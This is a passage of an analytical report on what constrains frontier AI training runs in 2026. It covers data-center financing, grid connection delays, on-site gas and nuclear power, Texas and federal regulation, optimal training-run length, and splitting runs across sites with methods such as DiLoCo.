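PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies between May and July, and none planned to cut their company's AI budget. But the commitments assume that revenue will keep rising quickly, so this problem would appear even if budgets only stopped growing.

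### Deals that shrank, failed or got more expensive

By the autumn of 2026, lenders and shareholders had become more selective:

| Company | Plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Volta, a neocloud | $5 billion loan | Banks raised the yield above 11% to find lenders |
| QTS, a data center operator | $800 million of debt | Cut to about $300 million |
| CleanSpark, building a data center for Meta | Financing for the project | Raised the money after big concessions to investors |
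| Firmus, a data center company | $5 billion share listing | Pulled or paused |
| AirTrunk REIT and SB Energy | Share listings | Pulled or paused |
| Holtec, a nuclear services company | Share listing | Withdrawn in September |

Firmus could not convince investors that it would meet its revenue forecasts while carrying about $30 billion of debt, according to The Business Times' *Market sell-off, rising rates test AI data centre deal boom* (2026). Having Meta as a customer doesn't guarantee that a weaker company can borrow easily, as CleanSpark's case shows in The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*.

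The Business Times' *Blackstone’s QTS is cutting AI debt sale by more than half*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that QTS wanted the money to replace an existing bank loan, and that its owner, Blackstone, chose to borrow less rather than pay a higher rate. The old loan can stay in place, so the smaller sale need not stop any construction.

Higher interest rates alone would add little to the cost of a cluster's chips. If a company borrows the money for the chips and repays it over five years, raising the rate from 5.75% to 11% adds about 15% to the yearly payment. With that increase, a developer whose costs grow 3.5× a year would reach its budget limit about six weeks sooner. Higher rates add more to the cost of buildings, because their debt lasts longer. Yields on the safest data center bonds rose from below 5% at the start of 2026 to nearly 7%, which adds about 18% to the yearly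 payment on a 20-year loan.

A refusal to lend at any price would do more damage. One large European bank told Bloomberg that it was close to its lending limit for the sector, and some insurers had reached or were nearing their own limits. Lenders also worry about contracts that let customers leave if a data center opens late, in some cases after a delay of three to six months. If a late grid connection causes such a delay, the owner could lose its tenant, so lenders have good reason to avoid sites where power is uncertain.

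The strongest companies could still raise very large sums. Anthropic sold its shares above its planned price range two weeks after a sharp fall in technology stocks. Prospective buyers had valued it at up to $2 trillion in early October, and some were considering $1.1 trillion by early November, but its share listing was still the largest in history. A funding squeeze like this one is therefore more likely to change who owns the new clusters than to stop the largest from opening.

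Investors also have limited patience with the hyperscalers. PYMNTS Intelligence reports that 52% of fund managers in Bank of America's November survey expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, and only 16% wanted companies in general to invest more.

SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, which will test the market more than Anthropic's listing. The company raised $75 billion when it listed in June and has agreed a $40 billion deal with Apollo to lease chips and servers, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Even if it saved all of that for 2027, it would cover only about 40% of the planned spending. SpaceX owns the site with the most computing capacity in the world, so if it can't raise the rest, a lack of money will limit the size of one of the leading clusters.

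## How fast electricity can be delivered to a cluster

An American data center takes 12 to 24 months to build, according to Rabobank, while a grid connection takes 36 to 84 months. If a developer applied for the connection when construction began, the finished building could be without power for one to six years.

The largest sites of 2026 opened much sooner than that. Their developers found places where the grid had spare capacity, or they installed their own power plants. Both options become harder as sites grow. During 2026, state and federal authorities also began to change the rules on who may connect to the grid.

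### Why a site waits

Before a large user connects, the grid operator studies whether the existing lines and power plants can handle the extra load. The result depends on what else is connecting nearby, so the operator may have to redo the study when another project joins or drops out. The current process at PJM, a regional operator, includes three complete studies of this kind, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*.

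A cluster may have to wait for new transmission lines if the existing ones can't carry its load. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings, and Oracle's Larry Ellison has said it could grow to as many as 20. But The Information reports that the Texas grid can supply only eight until new transmission lines are ready, which people involved in the project expect to take several years.

A site also needs large transformers to reduce the high voltage of the transmission lines to a level its equipment can use, and the wait for them is two to four years. An OpenAI manager told The Information that transformers had been so hard to get that the company almost considered assembling its own.

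Finally, the region needs enough firm capacity to serve the data center at the yearly peak. Data centers, which CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* compares to refineries, run as close to full load as possible at all hours to earn back their cost, so a gigawatt data center adds about a gigawatt to that peak. PJM forecast in 2025 that its peak demand would rise by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with 30 GW of that coming from data centers.

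PJM failed to buy enough generating capacity in its last two auctions. It now wants to buy another 6.8 GW to cover a shortfall in 2028–29 (Howland, 2026, *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs*). Faster studies would not fix a shortfall like this, because a project that passes its study still needs power plants that nobody has built.

### Why the queues exaggerate demand

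By August 2026, developers had asked to connect 474 GW of new demand to the grid run by ERCOT, the operator for most of Texas. That is more than five times the highest demand ERCOT has ever served, and data centers account for about 90% of the requested demand, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026).

Most of these projects will probably never open. A developer that needs one site can apply for several and build wherever the connection comes first. Holding a place is also cheap. Most large projects had to put up security of $50,000 per megawatt to enter ERCOT's first group study, Batch Zero, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). For a gigawatt that is $50 million, about 0.13% of the $38 billion that the data center would cost. Even if a developer abandoned a site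 and lost all of the security, that would be a small amount to pay for protection against delays at its other sites.

In September ERCOT sorted the projects by how firm they looked. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* gives the results:

| ERCOT's classification | Projects | Requested power |
|---|---|---|
| Base load, the top tier | 204 | 66.4 GW |
| Studied load | 158 | 127.9 GW |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 GW |

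Only 13% of the power in the table is in the top tier, and ERCOT placed those projects there conditionally. Some of the projects outside it may be real but less advanced. But the top tier alone would raise the state's record demand of just over 90 GW by almost three quarters, so Texas has a serious shortage of grid capacity even if none of the other projects in the queue are built.

Speculative requests also slow down the real ones, since the operator has to study both. A Texas law passed in 2025 tries to discourage speculative requests by requiring applicants to prove that they control a site, disclose duplicate requests within the state and pay for most of the grid upgrades they need (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase Project*). Applicants can still file requests in other states as well.

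### Ways round the wait

| Method | Cost per kilowatt | Timing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site gas generators | About $2,000 | Two years, if somebody has already ordered them | Anthropic, 1.7 GW |
| Contract with a nuclear plant | No purchase price | The plant already runs | Amazon, Pennsylvania, up to 960 MW |
| Solar panels and batteries | Perhaps $7,000 | Depends on land and permits | Google, through Intersect |
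| Cutting demand at peak hours | About $40 a year | March 2027 in PJM, if regulators approve | PJM's proposed services |

Developers have proposed more than 130 GW of on-site power for American data centers, over 80% of it from gas, according to Rabobank. These proposals may be as inflated as the queues. IFP argues that on-site generation is the most viable way to build 5 GW clusters in the United States within five years.

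The largest known purchase of gas generators by an AI company is Anthropic's. *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company committed $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of generators, or $2,000 per kilowatt. The price includes the engineering and construction capabilities needed to install them, and they should become available within two years. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that building a gas plant cost only $900 per kilowatt.

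The price is better documented than the buyer's identity. Piper Sandler, the investment bank that advised OnePWR Solutions on the sale, announced the $3.4 billion price but described the buyer only as a "frontier AI lab", according to Hong. The Financial Times identified the buyer as Anthropic. Reuters couldn't immediately verify that report, and neither company responded to questions, according to *Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports*.

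Other developers have bought many small turbines instead of a few large ones. Crusoe, the company building the Abilene site, acquired 29 turbines of 34 MW each, or 986 MW in total. xAI installed eight converted jet engines in Mississippi that together produce up to 400 MW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*. Small turbines suit a site that has no grid to back it up. If one of Crusoe's 29 fails, the site loses about 3% of its supply, so a few spares are enough to keep it running.

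A contract with an existing nuclear plant avoids the wait for generators. But it adds no electricity to the region, and the plant's previous customers have to replace the power they lose, which is especially difficult in PJM because capacity there is short. PJM has also proposed a 50 MW limit on the on-site generation that a retail customer may subtract from its grid usage, with exemptions that include older contracts, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). Under that rule, a new gigawatt data center connected to PJM's grid would need grid service for nearly its whole load, even if the generators were next to it.

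The campaign group Food & Water Watch estimates in *Bidding Against Bezos* that a data center running continuously at 1 GW would need nearly 20,000 acres of solar panels, or about 31 square miles, before counting storage. If the panels produce a quarter of their rated output on average and cost $1,000 per kilowatt, they would cost $4 billion. Sixteen hours of batteries at $200 per kilowatt-hour would add $3.2 billion. The total of $7.2 billion is more than three times the price of Anthropic's generators, though solar power requires no fuel.

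Seven billion dollars is still less than a fifth of the cost of a gigawatt data center, so a rich developer could afford it. Google has bought the power developer Intersect, which builds clean generation alongside new data centers, for $4.75 billion (Dallas Innovates' *TPG Rise Climate Completes $4.75B Sale of Intersect to Google*). A mix of solar, batteries and gas would need less land than solar alone and less fuel than gas alone.

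The cheapest way to get electricity to a cluster sooner is to use less power when the grid is under strain. Duke University researchers considered a cut of 0.5% of yearly electricity use. For a gigawatt data center that costs $8.5 billion a year, that cut would waste about $43 million a year, or $43 per kilowatt.

PJM's proposed services would let a data center connect sooner if it agreed to reduce its demand within five minutes of an instruction. PJM would suspend the service for 120 days after a first failure to do so and end it after a second. Leaving the servers in a 1 GW data center idle throughout a suspension would cost their owner about $1.8 billion, so a developer relying on the service would probably want batteries or backup generators as well.

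The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid across the central plains, already has a service that can supply customers for up to seven years while they wait. Its newly proposed alternative looks much less useful for a frontier cluster. SPP would cut customers' supply to zero whenever the local price of electricity rose above $25 per megawatt-hour, a threshold well below those three other operators have proposed. A cluster worth tens of billions of dollars would probably stand idle too often.

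### Why developers pay for faster power

In Epoch AI's cost model, the servers in a gigawatt data center cost about $5.5 billion a year whether they run or not. Electricity costs $0.59 billion a year at the usual rate, so paying twice that rate would add less than the cost of leaving the servers idle for six weeks.

If the servers are ready but the grid connection is a year away, waiting wastes $5.5 billion. Running the servers on generators for that year, at twice the price of grid power, would add $0.6 billion. Even if the developer had to pay double for five years to avoid the one-year wait, the extra $3 billion would be less than the loss from waiting.

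Twice the usual rate should be enough to pay for gas generators. A data center with 1 GW of IT power needs about 1.2 GW in total, or 1.5 GW of generators with a quarter more for spares. These cost $3 billion at Anthropic's price. If they last as long as the building's other equipment, the yearly payment is about $0.4 billion, or 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The doubled rate is 16.7 cents, which leaves 11 cents for fuel and maintenance, more than the usual price of grid power. A developer that scrapped the generators after three years would pay well over $1 billion a year for them, but it should have no trouble selling them during a shortage.

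The calculation assumes that the developer has already bought the servers, but a careful developer would wait until it was sure of the power. Anthropic described this approach in the filing for its share listing. It secures data centers early because they take longer to build and cost less than chips, and it orders the chips once its needs are clearer. If the power is late, a developer that has waited loses business but doesn't have servers sitting idle.

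The profit lost to a delay can still exceed the extra cost of electricity. By Nesov's figures, a gigawatt of cluster capacity rents for $10 billion to $15 billion a year under a long contract, while owning and running it costs $8.5 billion a year in Epoch AI's model. A year's delay therefore costs the owner $1.5 billion to $6.5 billion in profit. The lower figure is only two and a half times the extra cost of electricity, so the case for expensive power would weaken if rents fell much. A laboratory that trains its own models may lose more, because its competitors could release a better model in the meantime.

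Developers already pay for an early place on the grid. In 2026 Core Scientific, a data center company, paid about $444 million for an Oklahoma business with contracts for 440 MW of grid power, according to Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised the seller. That is roughly $1,000 per kilowatt, though the contracts alone could be worth less because the business may have owned other valuable assets. Even at the full price, a gigawatt would cost about $1 billion, which is only about as much as leaving a gigawatt of servers idle for two months.

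### When paying more doesn't help

If every developer follows this reasoning, they all order generators at once. Orders for gas turbines worldwide exceed 100 GW, while factories can make an estimated 60 to 70 GW, and the average delivery time in the United States has reached six years, according to Tom's Hardware. If factories can make 60 to 70 GW a year, they could fill 100 GW of orders in about a year and a half. A six-year wait would mean that orders are far above 100 GW, that factories produce much less than they could, or that the average includes the time to build the plant around the turbine.

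A buyer who pays more can move ahead of others, but this doesn't increase the number of turbines that factories produce. Anthropic took over orders for Caterpillar generators that OnePWR, which needed more financing, had placed about two years earlier. The last machines may arrive four years after OnePWR ordered them. Anthropic's money didn't speed up their delivery, but without it some might have gone to another buyer or been cancelled.

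Over several years, money can increase the supply of generating equipment. Musk's companies have begun making their own turbine blades and vanes, because some blades take 60 to 90 weeks to manufacture. Converge Digest reports that VoltaGrid, which supplies on-site power, has a backlog of 7.5 GW and expects an expanded factory in Texas to make about 300 MW of equipment a month. At that rate, VoltaGrid could fill the backlog, which runs through 2030, in just over two years. This suggests smaller generators will remain easier to get than the largest turbines.

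The turbine shortage is less severe for the largest run than for the industry as a whole. A 5 GW cluster would need about 7.5 GW of generators to cover cooling and spares. That is around a ninth of what turbine factories can make in a year, if the 60 to 70 GW figure is annual. One of the richest companies could plausibly secure that much.

The generators also need fuel, so a site without a gas pipeline still has to wait for one. Anthropic warned investors that it expects more competition for gas and pipeline capacity where the rules allow on-site generation.

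### The pause in Texas

A state can stop grid connections even when developers can pay for them, as Texas did in 2026. On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centers trying to connect to the ERCOT grid. The same day, ERCOT paused Batch Zero and stopped approving data centers of 75 MW or more to switch on. On September 21 Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centers.

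Sites that generate all their own power may be exempt from the grid pause, as may those in the 50 or so Texas counties outside ERCOT, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). But on-site gas plants need air permits, so the permit pause, which lasted eight weeks, threatened to block sites that planned to generate their own power from gas. Campaigners found that the regulator had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas projects despite the pause, while Abbott's office insisted that no permits had been approved.

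The regulator returned to normal permit reviews on November 16. The grid pause appears to still be in force, since no public notice had lifted it by November 28. By December 3, 95% of the projects in the audit had answered ERCOT's questions, and state regulators planned to discuss the findings on December 17, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

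The pause may continue after the audit ends. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep data center approvals on hold until legislators pass new laws, as La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports. She takes office on January 19. She would have support for a longer pause, because opposition to data centers had grown all year among both Democrats and Republicans, who worried about grid reliability, pollution from gas generators and the state's water supply.

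The pause has probably hurt small developers more than the companies that train frontier models. The first permit after the freeze reportedly went to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project. Kern observes that the projects going ahead have their own power and a customer, and cites a gas plant that Chevron is building for Microsoft without a grid connection.

Local opposition can still affect a site that avoids the grid. In Mississippi, the Southern Environmental Law Center is challenging the emissions permits for xAI's turbines. A moratorium in one county or city could block the expansion of an existing cluster, but it matters less to a developer that hasn't chosen a site and can build elsewhere.

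### Federal rules and household bills

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the regional grid operators outside Texas. On June 18, 2026, it ordered six of them to change their rules for large users or explain why the existing rules were good enough. It asked for clearer studies, protection for other customers, rules for data centers beside power plants, and services for users that can cut their demand. One of its commissioners said FERC would impose its own solutions if the operators fell short (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

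All six operators have now filed proposals. PJM proposes to study new data centers and power plants together in a single 12-month process, which it says should be twice as fast as the current one. But it expects to accept the first applications only in late November 2027. The studies for those projects would finish near the end of 2028, and the lines or plants they need would still have to be built, so the reform can do little for a cluster that has to open before 2029. The interim services for flexible users could help sooner.

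FERC has also blocked some of PJM's plans. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that in October FERC rejected most of a proposal to cut off large users that had no matching new generation, because the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory. FERC had already objected to parts of PJM's plan to buy 6.8 GW of capacity, including how PJM would divide the cost, which led PJM to postpone the purchase. Disputes over who should pay can therefore delay power plants even when people agree that the region needs them.

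Much of the opposition to data centers comes from people who expect to pay for them through their electricity bills. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) argues that data centers don't have to raise bills. If their demand raised prices by itself, regions with similar growth would see similar increases, and they don't. ITIF blames the way some regions set their charges, including the fees utilities pay to reserve generating capacity based on demand forecasts.

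In a working paper described by HEC Paris, Darmouni, Lehner and Zhang estimated the effects of 420 planned American data center developments. The effect on electricity prices may be modest nationally but much larger in a few exposed regions. This is compatible with ITIF's argument and helps explain why opposition can be intense in one state even when the national average price barely changes.

Regulators and politicians increasingly want data centers to cover these costs. A committee of the House of Representatives voted 52–0 for a bill that would make state regulators consider ways to charge data centers for them. SPP proposes that other customers pay at most $25 million of the cost of upgrades for each connection, and that the new user pay the rest. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centers need and to cover the price increases the data centers cause.

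Frontier developers can afford rules that make them pay the full cost of upgrades. Even $1 billion of upgrades would add less than 3% to the cost of a gigawatt data center. Paying this cost may also speed up construction if it reduces local opposition, whereas a moratorium stops a project no matter how much its owner is willing to pay.

### How often power is what delays a site

Developers seldom publish the reasons for a delay, and a late site often has more than one. Abilene was due to reach 1.2 GW by mid-2026. Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings by September 10. Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around November 1, though Oracle hasn't confirmed this. If that estimate is right, the site was about four months late. Transformers were hard to get, but chips and construction may have been late too.

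Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that the company didn't have enough electricity to run all the AI chips in its inventory, according to Tom's Hardware. This is the clearest evidence that a lack of power has kept working chips idle. Nadella had little reason to make it up, since it is embarrassing to own chips that can't run. But he didn't say how many chips were idle or for how long, and they may have been waiting for a finished building with power rather than for the grid to supply more electricity.

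Industry surveys support the same conclusion but deserve less weight. In a 2026 Bloom Energy report, summarized in Data Center Frontier's *The Gigawatt Bottleneck*, data center companies, utilities and equipment suppliers described electricity as a defining limit on expansion. Bloom Energy sells on-site power, so it has a commercial interest in that finding. SemiAnalysis also concluded at the end of 2025 that slow power delivery was the main constraint, according to Longport.

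The completed sites suggest shorter delays. Epoch AI finds that developers can build a gigawatt site in about 2.1 years, compared with the three to seven years Rabobank gives for a connection. However, developers chose those sites partly because they could get power there, so the figure leaves out projects that are still waiting or were abandoned. Allianz does count delayed and cancelled projects, and finds that they make up half of the American capacity planned for 2026, but its count is not limited to sites for frontier training.

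The evidence suggests that power has delayed the largest clusters by months, while smaller developers may wait for years. It doesn't show that power has delayed more sites than chips, construction or finance have. The delays could get longer as companies use up the sites where the grid has spare capacity. Twenty buildings at Abilene would have about 2.1 GW of IT power, compared with 0.8 GW today, but OpenAI can't reach that level on grid power alone until the new transmission lines are ready. To use that much power sooner, OpenAI would need more generators at Abilene or room at its other sites.

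## Whether a run can be spread over more time or more sites

A developer that can't get more power at a site can train for longer or split the run across several sites. But a longer run delays the model's release, and multiple sites need a fast network between them.

### Why runs don't last for years

Chips and training methods keep improving, so a developer that starts later can do more with each day of computing. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, used this to work out how long a run should last. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants as much computation as possible by a deadline:

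Computation by the deadline = speed the budget buys at the start × time left until the deadline

The speed grows at a rate g per year, where g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. For chips alone, Sevilla and colleagues put g at 0.28, so waiting a month buys about 2.3% more speed. If five years remain, that month is only 1.7% of the time left, and the developer should wait. If two years remain, it is 4.2%, and the developer should already have started. The gain from waiting equals the loss when the time left is:

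Best length of a run = 1 ÷ g

The more things improve while the developer waits, the larger g is and the shorter the best run:

| What improves during the wait | g | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and methods | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budget | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, methods and budget | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

A growing budget is a reason to wait only if the developer can't add chips during the run. If it can, money that arrives later can still buy chips for that run. The training method is harder to change midway, so better methods remain a reason to wait. In May 2026 Epoch AI added a case to the article in which all three things improve and the developer can add chips but can't change its method. In that case, the best length for a run is 10.2 months.

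Epoch AI has recalculated the limit with newer growth rates, leaving out growth in budgets. It estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, and that hardware price-performance improves 1.35× a year. That makes g equal to 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40, and the best length for a run 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

A run somewhat shorter than the limit loses little. By the same formula, with g at 1.40, a 100-day run gets 71% of the best possible result by the deadline, and a six-month run gets 94%. A developer gains very little by going from six months to nine, and it takes on more risk from hardware failures and from competitors releasing first. But a developer that already owns its chips and has no room for new ones gains only better methods by waiting, so its best run length rises to about 11 months.

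*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a post on LessWrong, tests the model against actual runs. A defender of the model concedes there that developers mostly choose the length of a run by comparing the improvement they see during training with the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. The defender still expects a limit of about a year to hold roughly, as long as chips and methods improve as fast as they have recently. Developers have reason to avoid very long runs either way, so the limit doesn't depend on anyone using the formula.

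### What growth loses when runs stop getting longer

Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3× to 1.5×), based on 38 models that were among the five largest when they came out. Extending the trend, it expects runs to reach the limit of roughly nine months in May 2027 (90% interval August 2025 to September 2029).

The estimated date for runs to reach 8.6 months may be too early. Many frontier runs lasted about 100 days in 2025, and if they lengthen by 1.4× a year, they will reach 8.6 months in mid-2028. If they lengthen by only 15% a year, in the middle of the range that EPRI and Epoch AI assumed, they won't reach that length until about 2032. But growth in compute slows as soon as runs lengthen more slowly, even if they are still shorter than 8.6 months.

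If compute has grown 5× a year and run duration 1.4× a year, then compute would grow 5 ÷ 1.4 = 3.6× a year without longer runs. At that rate, the largest run would grow about 46-fold over three years instead of 125-fold. Epoch AI attributes a larger share of growth since 2018, about a third, to longer runs. Removing that share from growth of 5× a year leaves 5^(2/3) = 2.9× a year, or about 25-fold over three years.

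If developers made up the difference with more chips, the power a run needs would grow 3.6× a year instead of 2.6×, assuming chips get 1.4× as efficient each year.

With a fixed power supply, a developer's compute would grow only 1.4× a year instead of doubling. Lengthening a run from 100 days to 8.6 months gives a one-time 2.6× increase in the computation a site can do, about as much as 14 months of power growth at the 2.27× a year in EPRI's example.

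### What sites have to exchange

At each training step, the model processes a batch of data and the chips calculate a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction and size of the change each parameter needs. The simplest way to split this work across sites is data parallelism, in which every site keeps a full copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The sites then combine their gradients so that they all make the same changes before the next step begins.

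Each gradient contains one number per parameter, so the amount of data depends on the size of the model and not on the amount of text in the batch. If the sites form a ring, each link has to carry roughly one full gradient in each direction:

Time to synchronize = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ bandwidth + signal delay

Epoch AI applied this in its 2025 study of a 10 GW run. It aimed to finish each exchange within 250 milliseconds on a ring 4,800 km long. Light in optical fiber takes 24 milliseconds to go round, which leaves 226 for sending the data. At 16 bits per parameter, that requires:

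| Model | Parameters | Data per exchange | Bandwidth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | 6.5 terabits | 29 terabits per second |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | 2 trillion | 32 terabits | 140 terabits per second |
| Epoch AI's example | 72 trillion | 1,150 terabits | 5,100 terabits per second |

For comparison, the MAREA cable under the Atlantic can carry 200 terabits per second. Microsoft said in 2025 that the network between its AI data centers supports up to 400 terabits per second, according to Lockwood's *Multicluster training*. If every link had that full capacity, it would be enough for a model with 5 to 6 trillion parameters.

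### A 10 GW run on 23 sites

Epoch AI chose 23 gas plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW of capacity that usually stands idle, and imagined a data center beside each one. Together the plants could power about 3.7 million GB200-generation chips. At 30% utilization, those chips would perform 5 × 10^28 operations in about 100 days, 100 times as many as were used to train Grok 4.

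The study tests whether the network would slow this down:

1. The model trains on 2,000 trillion tokens, in batches of 1.1 billion. That makes about 1.8 million steps.
2. To finish in 100 days, the cluster has to complete a step every 4.8 seconds.
3. With links of 6,000 terabits per second, an exchange takes about 220 milliseconds, including the signal delay.
4. Even if the chips sit idle during every exchange, the run takes at most 5% longer, or five extra days.

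The network would cost about $410 million, with $290 million for laying the fiber and $120 million for switches. The data center buildings would cost $90 billion and the racks of chips over $150 billion, so the network would add less than 0.2% to the total.

The result depends heavily on the batch size. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns at each step. Epoch AI extrapolated its batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from published experiments, while the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was trained on batches of at most 63 million. With batches that small, the cluster would have to complete a step every 0.27 seconds, and the exchanges could lengthen the run by almost 80%. More fiber would reduce the added time, but the signal delay alone would still add 9%.

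In practice, chips can do part of the exchange while still calculating, which would reduce these losses. Epoch AI also chose a demanding case by assuming that the whole run is pretraining, the main pass through the data. Its conclusion that a network of this size is technically feasible seems sound, but the 5% figure relies on batches far larger than any it could cite from a published run.

### Exchanging updates less often

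Sites without the fiber can still train a model together by exchanging data less often. In DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends the total change in its parameters. The sites merge their changes and continue from the result. The original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

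If the sites in the 10 GW example exchanged data only once every 100 steps, each exchange could take 24 seconds under the same 5% limit. The links would then need 48 terabits per second instead of several thousand. Later versions reduce the required bandwidth further by sending the model in pieces while training continues and by using 4 bits per parameter instead of 16.

The drawback is that the copies drift apart between exchanges, so each operation may improve the merged model less. Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If this loss of efficiency keeps growing at the same rate, 23 sites would need about 1.8 times as much computation to produce an equally good model. A 100-day run would take an extra 84 days, compared with an extra five if the sites were connected with enough fiber. A developer that can afford $240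 billion of data centers would do much better to spend $410 million on the network.

Other results suggest a smaller loss. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) trained models of 4 and 10 billion parameters, and DiLoCo did better than ordinary data parallelism with less than a hundredth of the communication. This is consistent with Epoch AI's figure, which compares DiLoCo on one site with DiLoCo on eight. DiLoCo can do better than ordinary training on one site and still get worse as sites are added.

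*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, goes further by letting each group of chips continue without waiting for the others. A central program collects updates from whichever groups are ready, merges them and sends the result back. The method matched ordinary training with eight groups on models of up to 9 billion parameters, but quality fell slightly with 16 groups in tests on a smaller model.

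Letting the groups run independently also reduces the time lost to broken chips. In simulations with 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, some chip fails every 26 seconds. Ordinary training then did useful work 58% of the time, even when it could carry on without the failed chips, compared with 88% for eight independent groups. (Douillard's 2026 announcement for Google, *Decoupled DiLoCo*, gives 27% for a version of ordinary training that has to stop for every failure.) On these figures, a very large cluster could gain about as much from fewer stoppages as Epoch AI thinks it would lose by splitting into eight. However, the failure rate is an assumption, and nobody has tested the method on a million real chips.

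### What developers have actually done

Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with this method across four regions of the United States, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional methods over the same links. The paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a developer would reserve more bandwidth for a large run. The model is also far smaller than frontier models, with about 3% as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B.

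Developers have split much larger runs too, probably over shorter distances. Google said it trained the first Gemini models across several sites, with each group of 4,096 chips holding one copy of the model, and OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5, according to Lockwood. The distance between those clusters is unclear. Epoch AI suspects that Google trained Gemini 2.5 in two to four neighboring buildings. It also reports that Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

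These cases show that ordinary data parallelism works between clusters, but they don't show that a developer has used distant sites to overcome a shortage of power. SemiAnalysis reported in 2024 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to train across several campuses. Two years later, the only site OpenAI named for GPT-6 Astra was Abilene. A run that needs 270 MW fits on one campus, so a developer has little reason to accept the extra complexity of using several.

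Smaller groups have spread runs out the most, because they have no large site. They train over the ordinary internet on computers that many people own. Their largest pretraining runs used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. Epoch AI expects internet training to remain behind the frontier this decade, mainly because these groups can't gather enough chips.

### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread

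After pretraining, developers improve a model with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the training chips adjust the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts takes most of the chip time, because the model writes them one token at a time and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory.

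The chips that generate attempts receive a copy of the model and send back text, which takes very little bandwidth. They don't need to exchange gradients. They can work with a slightly old copy, often two to five updates behind, so they keep generating while the next one arrives. For the 72-trillion-parameter model, sending a copy at 8 bits per parameter over a link of one terabit per second would take about ten minutes. That would be far too slow for pretraining with a full exchange every five seconds, but it could be acceptable for generating attempts.

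The company Prime Intellect demonstrated this with INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. More than 800 computers or groups of chips generated attempts. In total, they used four times as much compute as the chips that updated the model, partly because the system discarded sets of attempts that were no use for training. At that ratio, a developer with 1 GW at its main site could use another 4 GW elsewhere without a special network.

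Frontier runs may not have the same ratio. Prime Intellect ran the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, at one site. The extra sites also add less to a run's total FLOP than to its chip time, since chips do little arithmetic while waiting for data from memory. Even so, as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training budget, the part of a run that has to stay at one site or on a very fast network gets smaller.

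### How much of the power limit remains

A developer that splits a run across sites doesn't need 5 or 10 GW in one place. It is limited instead by the total power it can gather, which Epoch AI put at 2 to 45 GW for 2030. OpenAI's Stargate sites, for example, should have a total of just over 9 GW by 2029, while the largest single campus expected in 2028 should have about 2.7 GW. If a run's power needs grow 2.27× a year, using 9 GW instead of 2.7 GW allows roughly another year and a half of growth. After that, runs can grow only as fast as the developer's total supply.

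Smaller sites don't necessarily get power quickly. Epoch AI reports that requests to connect 200 MW or more take over 55 months, and every site in its example exceeds 200 MW. Most of the 23 gas plants are also in the region served by PJM, which is already short of generating capacity. The plants are idle for most of the year because they are reserved for the hours of highest demand, so the data centers would have to cut their use at those times or bring their own generators. Epoch AI says these plants are unlikely to have so much power to offer, and uses them only to show how much may be available nearby.

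Developers would still rather build one large campus. Every link between sites can fail, each location has its own permits and labor shortages, and a future training method might need more communication than the links allow. Crusoe, for example, designed a campus in Wyoming to start at 1.8 GW and grow to as much as 10 GW. Epoch AI expects developers to make single sites as large as they can and to split runs when they have no better option, most likely above 10 GW.

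A power shortage at one site is unlikely to stop the largest runs from growing if the developer can get power at its other sites in time, but a nationwide shortage would still limit their growth.

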